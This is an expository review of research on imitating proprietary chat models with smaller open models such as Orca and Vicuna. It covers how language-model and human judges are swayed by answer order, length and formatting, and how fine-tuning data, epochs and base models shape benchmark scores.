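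Both Orca models beat LLaMA-2-Chat on the three exams but score lower in conversation. One would expect the opposite if they had learned only a pleasing style. Mitra and colleagues attribute Orca 2's weak second turns in MT-Bench to the lack of conversations in its training data. Both Orca models score well below GPT-4 on every measure.

The jump in arithmetic between Orca 1 and Orca 2 is hard to attribute to better strategies, because Orca 2's new data includes training problems from GSM8K. The gain in knowledge is modest. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has a published MMLU score of 54.8% with solved examples in the prompt, three points below Orca 2's. The researchers say this kind of training does not necessarily teach a model new knowledge. They recommend Orca 2 for reasoning about text the user supplies or, after further training, for narrow specialities.

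The hallucination rate in the table also concerns supplied text. It is the share of a model's answers and summaries that GPT-4 judged to contain claims the source document did not support. Orca 2's average rate was half of Orca 1's, but almost all of the improvement came from one of the three tests, writing medical notes from doctor-patient conversations, where the rate fell from 43% to 10%. Orca 2's new training data contains synthetic examples of nearly the same task, some of them written under instructions to avoid fabrication. The rate rose from 10.4% to 11.5% on questions about web pages.

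The cautious message nearly tripled Orca 2's hallucination rate. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model had extrapolated from the document while reasoning, then included those extrapolations in the summary. Many of them were true but had no basis in the source.

Orca 2 did better on TruthfulQA than other models of its size. The researchers used a multiple-choice version, which tests whether a model can pick out the true statement. It does not measure how often the model makes false statements when it writes its own answers, and it gives no credit for "No comment".

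### Do the explanations make the difference?

Orca 1 scored 47.8% on BBH, more than twice the 23.3% that *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo et al., 2023) reports from earlier work for the 13B Vicuna. The two scores come from separate evaluations. ChatGPT's average differs by more than six points between them, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between Orca 1 and Vicuna.

Some of the gap probably reflects the format of the answers. On a logic puzzle with seven options, where guessing would score 14%, Vicuna scored 1.2%. A score that far below chance suggests that many of its replies did not name an option in a form the scoring recognised. Orca was trained on FLAN, which has many multiple-choice questions, while Vicuna was trained on free-form chat.

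Practice on FLAN may account for much of the rest. Google trained Flan-T5 on FLAN's tasks, with explanations for only nine of them. Kim and colleagues report that its 11-billion-parameter version averages 47.1% on BBH when it answers directly, about the same as Orca 1. The comparison is loose because Flan-T5 has a different base model and the scoring took its most probable option as its answer, so it could not lose points for formatting. Still, a model can reach Orca 1's level on BBH with hardly any explanations in its training data.

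Kim and colleagues then trained Flan-T5 further on 1.84 million explanations by Codex, an OpenAI model, covering 1,060 tasks. On a slightly larger set of BBH tasks, accuracy with written reasoning rose from 34.1% to 38.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 38.6% to 42.2% for the larger one. But the original Flan-T5 models scored higher when they answered directly, and the new models in their best mode beat those scores by only 1.3 and 1.6 points. Extra training may account for part of these gains.

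Another of their runs is more favourable to explanations. They trained the original T5 base model on the 1.84 million explained examples alone, and the 11-billion-parameter version reached 40.0%. Flan-T5 reached 41.0% after training on 15 million examples, mostly with bare answers. An explained example therefore seems to teach more than a bare one, although it also contains more text. Variety also mattered, as 10,000 explanations spread over all 1,060 tasks worked better than 180,000 from nine.

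More training data can produce differences as large as those between Orca and its rivals. *AgentInstruct* compares two versions of Mistral 7B, one trained on 3.8 million examples from the data of both Orca models and other collections, and the other on those examples plus 22 million new ones. With the larger dataset, BBH rose from 48.6% to 61.8% and MMLU from 60.3% to 70.0%. The new examples also covered more skills and came from a more elaborate process, so the comparison doesn't separate quantity from variety, but it shows how much scores can change when both datasets already contain explanations.

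To isolate the effect of explanations, an experiment has to keep the questions and the base model fixed. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. For each of 18 tasks, the researchers trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on bare answers and another on the same kind of answers preceded by GPT-3.5's explanations, with identical settings. They kept only explanations that led to the right answer. Explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of arithmetic problems, and by 51 points on GSM8K, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Accuracy at judging whether two questions mean the same thing fell by 9 points, or by 5 after the researchers tuned the training settings.

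To test whether the longer format alone had lowered accuracy, they replaced each explanation on three tasks with meaningless placeholders of the same length. Accuracy returned to the level of the student trained on bare answers, so the content of the explanations had caused the drop. In most of the errors they examined, the student had reasoned incorrectly and then followed that reasoning to a wrong answer. Mixing several tasks in one training set did not change which tasks gained and which lost. These results support Orca 2's premise that a small model should explain some answers and give others directly, though none of the students was a general chat assistant. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) also holds the teacher and prompts fixed, but compares long reasoning traces with ordinary answers.

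Even where explanations help, the student may not be using them to reason. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on common-sense questions and varied the position of the explanation. Google's Gemma-2B scored 68.5% on one test after training on bare answers, 70.6% with the explanation before the answer and 72.6% with the explanation after it. A student that answers first cannot use an explanation it hasn't written yet. Shuffling the words of the explanations that came after the answer lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, but shuffling those that came before it lowered accuracy to 25.8%.

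Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit during training comes from a few key words that link the question to the answer. They did not test arithmetic, where writing out the steps can also help when the model answers. The model that Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned solved four times as many problems when it showed its working.

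## What human and model judges preferred

Tests such as GSM8K have answer keys, but most requests to a chat assistant have no single right answer, so researchers also compare models by preference. A judge, either a person or a strong language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. GPT-4 was the judge for Vicuna's best-known result.

### The 90% claim

The Vicuna Team chose eight categories of question, including role play, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up). For each category, they selected ten questions written by GPT-4. They then showed GPT-4 each question with two answers, one from Vicuna and one from another model, and asked it to score both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The table gives the totals over all 80 questions.

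| Vicuna-13B's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (base model) | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The claim that Vicuna has more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality comes from the last row. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45% of the questions. The Vicuna team attached an asterisk to the 90% and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". They also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

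A ratio of total scores is a poor measure of quality. By the same arithmetic, the base LLaMA has 74% of Vicuna's quality, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to it on more than 90% of the questions. GPT-4 gave even weak answers fairly high scores, which makes large differences between models look small. The scores also depend on which model is being compared, as Vicuna averaged 8.8 out of 10 against Alpaca and 8.0 against ChatGPT.

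### How far GPT-4 can be trusted as a judge

The order of the two answers matters as well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers to the same 80 questions twice, swapping the order the second time. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51% of the questions when its answer came first and on 24% when it came second. GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on 37 of the 80 questions, despite an instruction to ignore the order. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2 questions when its answer came first and 66 when it came second. The order hardly mattered when the models differed greatly in quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna beat Alpaca on 92.5% of the questions in either order.

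Three of the researchers also labelled each comparison between Vicuna and ChatGPT as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 53% of the time, while a single annotator matched it 72% of the time. The human figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain before scoring and averaged several judgments with the two answers in both orders, it matched the majority 62.5% of the time.

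Zheng and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on GPT-4 as a judge using MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. They collected about 3,000 votes on six models from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they treated as experts. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, and two experts agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for the first turn were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

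Differences in method help explain the gap between 85% and 53%. Wang, Li and colleagues counted ties and tested one closely matched pair of models, whereas the six models on MT-Bench range from GPT-4 to the base LLaMA, so many of the comparisons are easy. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. GPT-4 can therefore tell a good assistant from a bad one, but it is less reliable when comparing ChatGPT with a student that imitates it, which is the comparison that matters most here.

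High agreement also doesn't prove either judge is right, since both may overlook the same mistake. When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have pointed out something the experts had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive.

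GPT-4's weakness in grading mathematics is easier to measure because the right answers are known. Zheng and colleagues took ten mathematics questions, paired the answers of LLaMA and Vicuna, and presented each pair in both orders. GPT-4 marked a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. One question asks for the cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One model answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 calculated the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295 and marked that answer correct. It answered $280 when asked the question on its own. The failures fell to 6 in 20 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 in 20 when the prompt also contained a solution it had written without seeing the other models' answers.

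### The crowd study and the measures of style

Gudibande and colleagues asked both people and GPT-4 to compare their student models with ChatGPT. They recruited 71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used 255 prompts that did not closely resemble the training data. In each comparison, a worker saw unlabeled answers from ChatGPT and a student in random order, and could rate them equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority rating determined the result.

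Raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it does not mean that they preferred the student. Two equally good models would produce the same figure if raters declared a tie 40% of the time and each model won 30%. The researchers had removed coding prompts, which crowd workers cannot review reliably, so the comparison left out one of the students' weaker subjects.

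Human ratings soon levelled off as the researchers added more imitation data, but kept rising with the size of the base model. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

Gudibande and colleagues compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on several measures of style to find out what the students had learned. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which shows roughly how high a perfect imitator would score.

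| Measure | Base LLaMA | Student, 20 million tokens | Student, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

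Most of the change came in the first 20 million tokens, and by 150 million the student was close to the ceiling on everything except word choice. The list measure is flawed because a model that answered every question with a list would score 100%. The correlation in length is better evidence because a student can raise it only by matching when ChatGPT writes long answers and when it writes short ones.

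Zheng and colleagues found that a model can learn a style that GPT-4 rates highly from even less text. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 2.74 out of 10 on MT-Bench before fine-tuning, 6.00 after training on the full set of conversations, and 5.95 after training on the "Selected" subset of about 3,000 sequences. The subset has 4.8 million tokens, about 1.3% of the full set, and training on it barely raised the model's MMLU score. The difference in epochs weakens the comparison, and so does the fact that the subset consists of conversations with GPT-4, which was also the judge.

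Using the same model as teacher and judge can bias the result. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges usually favour students trained on the judges' own outputs, and that the effect is larger for smaller students. One suggested explanation is that small models mainly learn features that recur often, such as format, which the judge then rewards. The same concern applies to Orca 2's MT-Bench scores, because GPT-4 was both one of its teachers and the judge.

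### Length and formatting

Students trained on ShareGPT write long answers with many lists and headings. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested how much this might help by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on a dozen datasets. They evaluated the students with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher. The student trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of the comparisons, the Alpaca student 21.9%, and a student trained on FLAN's short answers 3.2%.

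Across the datasets, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a student's answers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues do not believe that GPT-4 judged answers on token count alone. Better teachers also tend to write more, so length and quality are hard to separate. When GPT-4 answered Alpaca's instructions in place of text-davinci-003, the training answers became two and a half times as long, and the student's win rate rose from 21.9% to 63.1%.

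To isolate the effect of length, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) later compared the ordinary answers of one version of GPT-4 with answers the same model gave when asked to be concise or as detailed as possible. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that GPT-4, as a judge, had given length more weight than people do.

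Newer judges still have such biases, though they differ from model to model. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. Each judge's score was its share of verdicts for markdown minus its share for plain prose, so a neutral judge would score 0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. When judges compared an answer with a version padded to nearly three times its length, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the longer version (0.40) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12).

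Soumik also reports that the order of the answers now has a negligible effect, but he measured this with pairs of identical answers. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 already called identical answers a tie, yet they were strongly biased by order when the answers were only similar. Soumik's test therefore cannot show whether this bias has gone away.

People respond to presentation too. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. They estimated how each feature of an answer relates to its chance of winning, controlling for the model that wrote it and the other features. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 52.6%. The corresponding increase in odds was 8%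 for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary within short stretches of text.

Small advantages add up for a model that formats all its answers heavily. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all these features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, but the adjusted ranking agreed no better with benchmark results than the raw one. On a broad index of capabilities that covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Stronger models may also present their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the bias. Because the votes are observational, the researchers cannot say how much of the relationship is bias.

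Bold text had a 16% advantage when people voted after one question, but only 3% when they voted after several. Reading more answers may not explain the difference, because people chose for themselves whether to continue a conversation. Still, Vicuna's 80 questions were all single-turn, the setting in which formatting was most strongly related to votes.

### Why judges miss factual errors

Preference tests usefully measure whether a model does what the user asks. Base models often don't, and any reader can see that. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, a user asked for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA repeated three times that the money supply increases. Vicuna described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4 preferred its answer as more helpful and detailed.

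GPT-4 also described Vicuna's answer as accurate, but the answer was wrong on a basic point. It said that bond purchases may push up mortgage rates, when they normally push them down. GPT-4's verdict reflected only that the answer was more helpful than LLaMA's.

In a starker example, Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT and the student how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT correctly explained that actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, whose estimates make learning more stable. The student wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, although standard REINFORCE has no critic. The researchers marked every point on the student's list as wrong. A rater who does not know the subject sees two confident answers with the same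 structure, and checking them could take longer than the task allows.

The win rates on MT-Bench fit this explanation. Each figure below is a model's average win rate against the other models in the test, so Vicuna's 47.5% does not mean that it nearly matched GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT.

| Category | Base LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 10.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
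| Science and engineering | 6.8% | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Writing | 15.1% | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Role play | 15.1% | 39.2% | 60.6% |
| Coding | 2.1% | 36.9% | 55.0% |
| Extracting information | 9.3% | 29.2% | 48.8% |
| Reasoning | 7.8% | 20.1% | 32.6% |
| Mathematics | 7.5% | 18.0% | 63.8% |

Vicuna is six points behind GPT-3.5 in the humanities and 46 points behind in mathematics. Part of the difference is probably due to Vicuna being poor at mathematics, but the human judges could also consult a reference solution for some questions, such as those in mathematics and reasoning. An essay on economic policy has no reference solution, so a judge has to notice the errors unaided.

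Several later studies suggest that people often don't notice factual errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations in which users chose between answers. Only 12 answers made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. One user who did catch a model making things up was an expert on the subject, Italian comics.

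Some features of an answer make people trust it more without making it more accurate. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated more references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. The student models in Gudibande and colleagues' study copied an authoritative tone faster than any other feature.

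Some of the features that influence human judges also influence model judges, so switching to models does not solve the problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did.

The question judges are asked also affects the result. Wang, Ivison and colleagues asked 18 expert annotators whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning it addressed the request without significant errors or repetition. They compared a 7-billion-parameter student trained partly on GPT outputs with a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. The student had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval (48.6% against 43.4%), but the annotators found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

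## Benchmark comparisons of data, data size and base model

Tests with answer keys avoid part of this problem, because a confident wrong answer earns no marks. In 2023, three research groups trained LLaMA models on ShareGPT conversations and tested them this way. All the resulting models scored well below ChatGPT, but the groups disagreed about whether the training had raised MMLU scores.

### The three experiments

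Gudibande and colleagues varied the base model, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and the amount of training data, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Their broad dataset combined ShareGPT with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a dataset for comparing human and ChatGPT answers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. They tested the fine-tuned models on MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems.

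Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the small "Selected" subset of ShareGPT, the larger "Single" version, which contains only the first turn of each conversation, and the full dataset. They also trained LLaMA-13B on the full dataset.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared their dozen datasets and two mixtures by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on each. They also fine-tuned different base models on one mixture.

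### How much MMLU rose

Zheng and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model show MMLU rising with every increase in ShareGPT data. The prompts contained five solved examples.

| Training data | Tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base LLaMA-7B) | – | 35.2% | 2.74 |
| Alpaca | 4.4 million | 40.1% | 4.54 |
| ShareGPT, "Selected" | 4.8 million | 37.3% | 5.95 |
| ShareGPT, "Single" | 184 million | 44.1% | 6.04 |
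| ShareGPT, full | 370 million | 47.1% | 6.00 |

The "Selected" subset gave nearly the whole gain on MT-Bench but only a sixth of the gain on MMLU. The 13-billion-parameter model gained less from the full dataset, rising from 47.0% to 52.1%. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%.

Alpaca's data has slightly fewer tokens than the "Selected" subset, yet it raised MMLU by more than twice as much. Alpaca contains 52,000 short tasks, while the subset contains 3,000 long conversations, so the number of different requests may matter more for MMLU than the amount of text.

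Gudibande and colleagues also put five solved examples in their MMLU prompts, but as they added broad data, accuracy on every benchmark they measured stayed flat or fell below the base model's.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested MMLU both with and without solved examples. The table gives their results for students trained on ShareGPT alone.

| Base model | Solved examples | Before | After | Change |
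|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0 | 31.5% | 44.5% | +13.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 5 | 33.8% | 39.5% | +5.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0 | 42.3% | 49.3% | +7.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5 | 46.4% | 47.7% | +1.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0 | 58.7% | 61.3% | +2.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 5 | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 |

At 13 billion parameters, adding solved examples to the prompt removed four fifths of the student's gain over the base model. The examples raised the base model's score by 4.1 points, presumably by showing it what kind of answer the test expects, and lowered the student's score by 1.6 points.

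### Why the studies disagree

The number of solved examples in the prompt could reconcile two of the studies. Gudibande and colleagues found little change, which is close to the 1.3-point gain that Wang, Ivison and colleagues measured in the same format. A gain that appears only without examples may come from familiarity with the test rather than from knowledge. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports the same effect in newer models. Fine-tuned versions of a base model appeared to beat it by 27% on average, but most of the difference disappeared after the base model also received some training on the test tasks. Some models distilled from strong teachers kept an advantage in reasoning.

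Test format does not explain Zheng and colleagues' large gains, since they also used five examples. Dataset size doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation either, because "Single" is only slightly larger than Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset, yet training on it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 8.9 points.

The mix of data might also explain the difference in results. More than two fifths of Gudibande and colleagues' examples came from HC3 and Discord, whereas the other two groups trained their student models on ShareGPT alone. The HC3 and Discord data may have helped less, but to explain the difference, they would have had to cancel most of the benefit of 50,000 ShareGPT conversations.

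The number of epochs may matter more. Gudibande and colleagues trained for one epoch, Wang, Ivison and colleagues for two, and Zheng and colleagues for three, and their five-shot gains increase in the same order. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested repetition on Qwen3-14B, a newer base model, using mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. They compared two runs with the same batch size and 640 updates each. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 73.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and one pass over 20,000 gave 70.5%. Long reasoning is harder to learn than ordinary chat, so the effect may be smaller for ShareGPT, but training for a single pass can understate how much a model can learn from a dataset.

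The learning rate is a less likely explanation, since it made no difference to MMLU scores in Pareja and colleagues' tests. Gudibande and colleagues' long warm-up could still have mattered, though.

Even the two studies with similar settings disagree on how much ShareGPT data helps. Wang, Ivison and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and maximum length as Zheng and colleagues, and their scores for the untuned LLaMA-13B are less than a point apart. With five examples in the prompt, training on ShareGPT added 5.1 points in Zheng and colleagues' study and 1.3 in the other. Zheng and colleagues' Vicuna run used more sequences, some filtering and one more epoch. None of the three groups changed these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

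### Multiple-choice accuracy and factual recall

A higher MMLU score would not prove that the student had learned facts in any case. MMLU requires a model to recognise the right answer among four, and a model with partial knowledge can eliminate some of the options. Factual recall requires it to produce the answer from its weights. The 13-billion-parameter student that Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained on ShareGPT improved on MMLU and got worse at recall:

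| Test | Base LLaMA-13B | After ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no solved examples | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| TyDiQA, no passage supplied | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| TyDiQA, passage supplied | 43.2 | 30.5 |
| GSM8K, with written working | 14.5 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| BBH, with written working | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| BBH, answer only | 37.1 | 23.1 |
| HumanEval, one try | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| HumanEval, ten tries | 28.6 | 34.1 |

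TyDiQA asks questions in 11 languages. The prompt usually includes a passage that contains the answer, which makes it a test of reading comprehension. On the version without the passage, which tests factual recall, the student's score fell by more than a third. Gudibande and colleagues similarly found that their students lost accuracy on Natural Questions after training on broad data.

These falls do not show that the students forgot facts. The score with the passage fell by 29%, and forgetting cannot explain that when the answer is in the prompt. Part of the reason is probably the way the tests score long replies. Suppose the question is when the first Harry Potter film came out, and the reference answer is "2001". A student that replies "It came out in 2001" is right, but exact match, the measure for Natural Questions, gives it 0. TyDiQA uses F1, which combines precision (the share of the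 reply's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the reply):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33$$

The reply loses two thirds of the marks because it is a full sentence. A student model trained on ShareGPT's long replies has had little training on one-word answers. The drop in BBH score from 37.1 to 23.1 when the student has to answer directly fits this explanation.

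Wang, Ivison and colleagues suggest that students may also have lost some ability in languages other than English, because most of the datasets contain little text in those languages. Their results fit the style explanation better. Open Assistant, which contains human-written conversations in many languages, lowered the TyDiQA score with the passage provided to 33.4. Dolly, written by Databricks employees, raised it to 46.5, and FLAN, which has short answers, raised it to 47.2.

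Scores on TruthfulQA moved in the opposite direction from recall. In Wang, Ivison and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning LLaMA-30B on ShareGPT raised its share of truthful answers from 36% to 81% but lowered its share of informative answers from 92% to 71%. Some of the improvement therefore came from giving less information.

The gains in arithmetic and programming are also uneven. The 13-billion-parameter student solved more GSM8K problems only when it wrote out its working. Its score on a sample of 200 problems then rose from 14.5% to 27.0%, a gain of 25 correct answers that is unlikely to be chance. The 7-billion-parameter student did not improve (10.0% before training and 9.5% after), while the 65-billion-parameter one rose from 50% to 59%. On HumanEval, the 13-billion-parameter student was no more likely to write a working program on the first try, which matches Gudibande and colleagues'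 flat results, but it was more likely to write at least one in ten tries.

Ren and colleagues' experiment is a clearer case of exam scores rising without new facts. They trained the model only on mathematics problems, but its score on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, rose from 61.8% to 74.4%. Training on the same problems with the long reasoning removed gave 69.1%. A model cannot learn law or biology from solutions to mathematics problems, so the improvement must come from better use of what it already knew, or from the mathematics questions in the test.

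### Broad and targeted imitation

Fine-tuning on broad data failed on Natural Questions, but fine-tuning on a small targeted dataset did much better. To build that dataset, Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-and-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of the pairs and asked for similar questions about Wikipedia-like subjects, with answers of a few words. This produced 6,000 examples.

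| Training data | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT, the teacher model, scored 31, so the targeted examples closed seven points of the eleven-point gap between it and LLaMA-13B. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitating one behaviour of a proprietary model is far more feasible than imitating all of its behaviours.

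It is less clear what the student learned from the 6,000 examples. They can contain only a few thousand facts, and most of the test questions are about other facts, although ChatGPT may have happened to generate some of the same questions. The examples also taught the student to give the short answers that score well under exact match. This matters most if the test prompt had no solved examples. The paper's description of the method mentions three, but its results table labels the test zero-shot. Some of the rise from 15 for the broad student to 27 for the targeted one is therefore probably due to answer format.

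A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained base models of around 7 billion parameters on ten datasets, using 1,000 examples from each in the main comparison. FLAN's data, which includes training questions from Natural Questions, raised scores on that test but lowered them on most others. A thousand examples could hardly have supplied the facts needed for the test, so the models must mainly have become better at giving answers they already had.

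Targeted data can also improve skills, even if it contains no facts. In Wang, Ivison and colleagues' comparison, Code-Alpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples from text-davinci-003, raised LLaMA-13B's first-try success on HumanEval from 16.2% to 21.3%. The much larger ShareGPT dataset did not raise it. A collection of 100,000 examples with human-written reasoning raised the model's GSM8K score from 14.5% to 40.0%, compared with 27.0% for ShareGPT.

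*The Distillation Game* (2026) repeats the arithmetic result with a newer student, Llama-3.2-3B, and newer teachers. The base model solved 0.8% of GSM8K, and training on questions with bare answers raised this to 3.4%. Training on solutions written by Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini raised it to between 52% and 55%. The base model's low score suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form, but training on bare answers also provided examples of that form and raised the score only slightly, so most of the gain came from the written solutions. They added less on MATH, a harder test, where training on bare answers raised the score from 1% to 11% and training on the teachers' solutions raised it to between 12% and 16%.

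### A better base model or more imitation data

Gudibande and colleagues found that benchmark scores improved steadily with larger base models but did not improve with more imitation data. They argue that a model gets most of its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already has. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of a pretraining dataset, so they consider it unreasonable to expect that data to make up the difference between LLaMA and ChatGPT. They conclude that open developers should concentrate on building better base models.

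Wang, Ivison and colleagues provide the strongest support. They trained four base models of nearly equal size on the same mixture of human-written and GPT-written data. Scores are percentages, and the AlpacaEval score is the win rate against text-davinci-003.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval, ten tries | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6 | 13.5 | 27.9 | 24.1 | 8.9 | 25.9 |
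| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8 | 16.0 | 29.2 | 32.8 | 20.9 | 23.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 25.0 | 38.5 | 43.5 | 29.1 | 48.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 37.0 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 33.9 | 57.3 |

Every score rises with the amount of pretraining, except that OPT slightly outscores Pythia on AlpacaEval. The models also differ in the quality of their pretraining text and in other ways, so the number of tokens may not fully explain the differences in scores. Switching to a better teacher, from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4, to answer Alpaca's instructions raised the 13-billion-parameter student's MMLU score by 1.9 points, from 45.0 to 46.9, which is less than the 4.4-point difference between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

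Whether the base model or the data matters more depends on the skill, as the same study's results for the 13-billion-parameter models show:

| | MMLU, LLaMA | MMLU, LLaMA-2 | GSM8K, LLaMA | GSM8K, LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.3 | 52.0 | 14.5 | 25.0 |
| After fine-tuning on the mixture | 49.3 | 52.3 | 40.5 | 53.0 |

On MMLU, changing the base model alone raised the score by 9.7 points, and the mixture then added only 0.3. On GSM8K, the mixture added 26 to 28 points and the change of base model added 10 to 13. The mixture's gain on GSM8K suggests that suitable training data helps, but not necessarily that imitation does, because the mixture includes the human-written reasoning examples that alone raised LLaMA-13B's GSM8K score to 40.0.

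In reply to Gudibande and colleagues, Wang, Ivison and colleagues agree that existing datasets do not bring student models close to the best proprietary models. Their 65-billion-parameter Tülu solved 49% of HumanEval problems within ten tries, while ChatGPT solved 88%. But they found large differences between datasets, and infer that imitation could bring significant gains if the data covered a wide enough range of skills. Gudibande and colleagues do not rule this out, but they think it would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, and doubt that the effort would be worthwhile.

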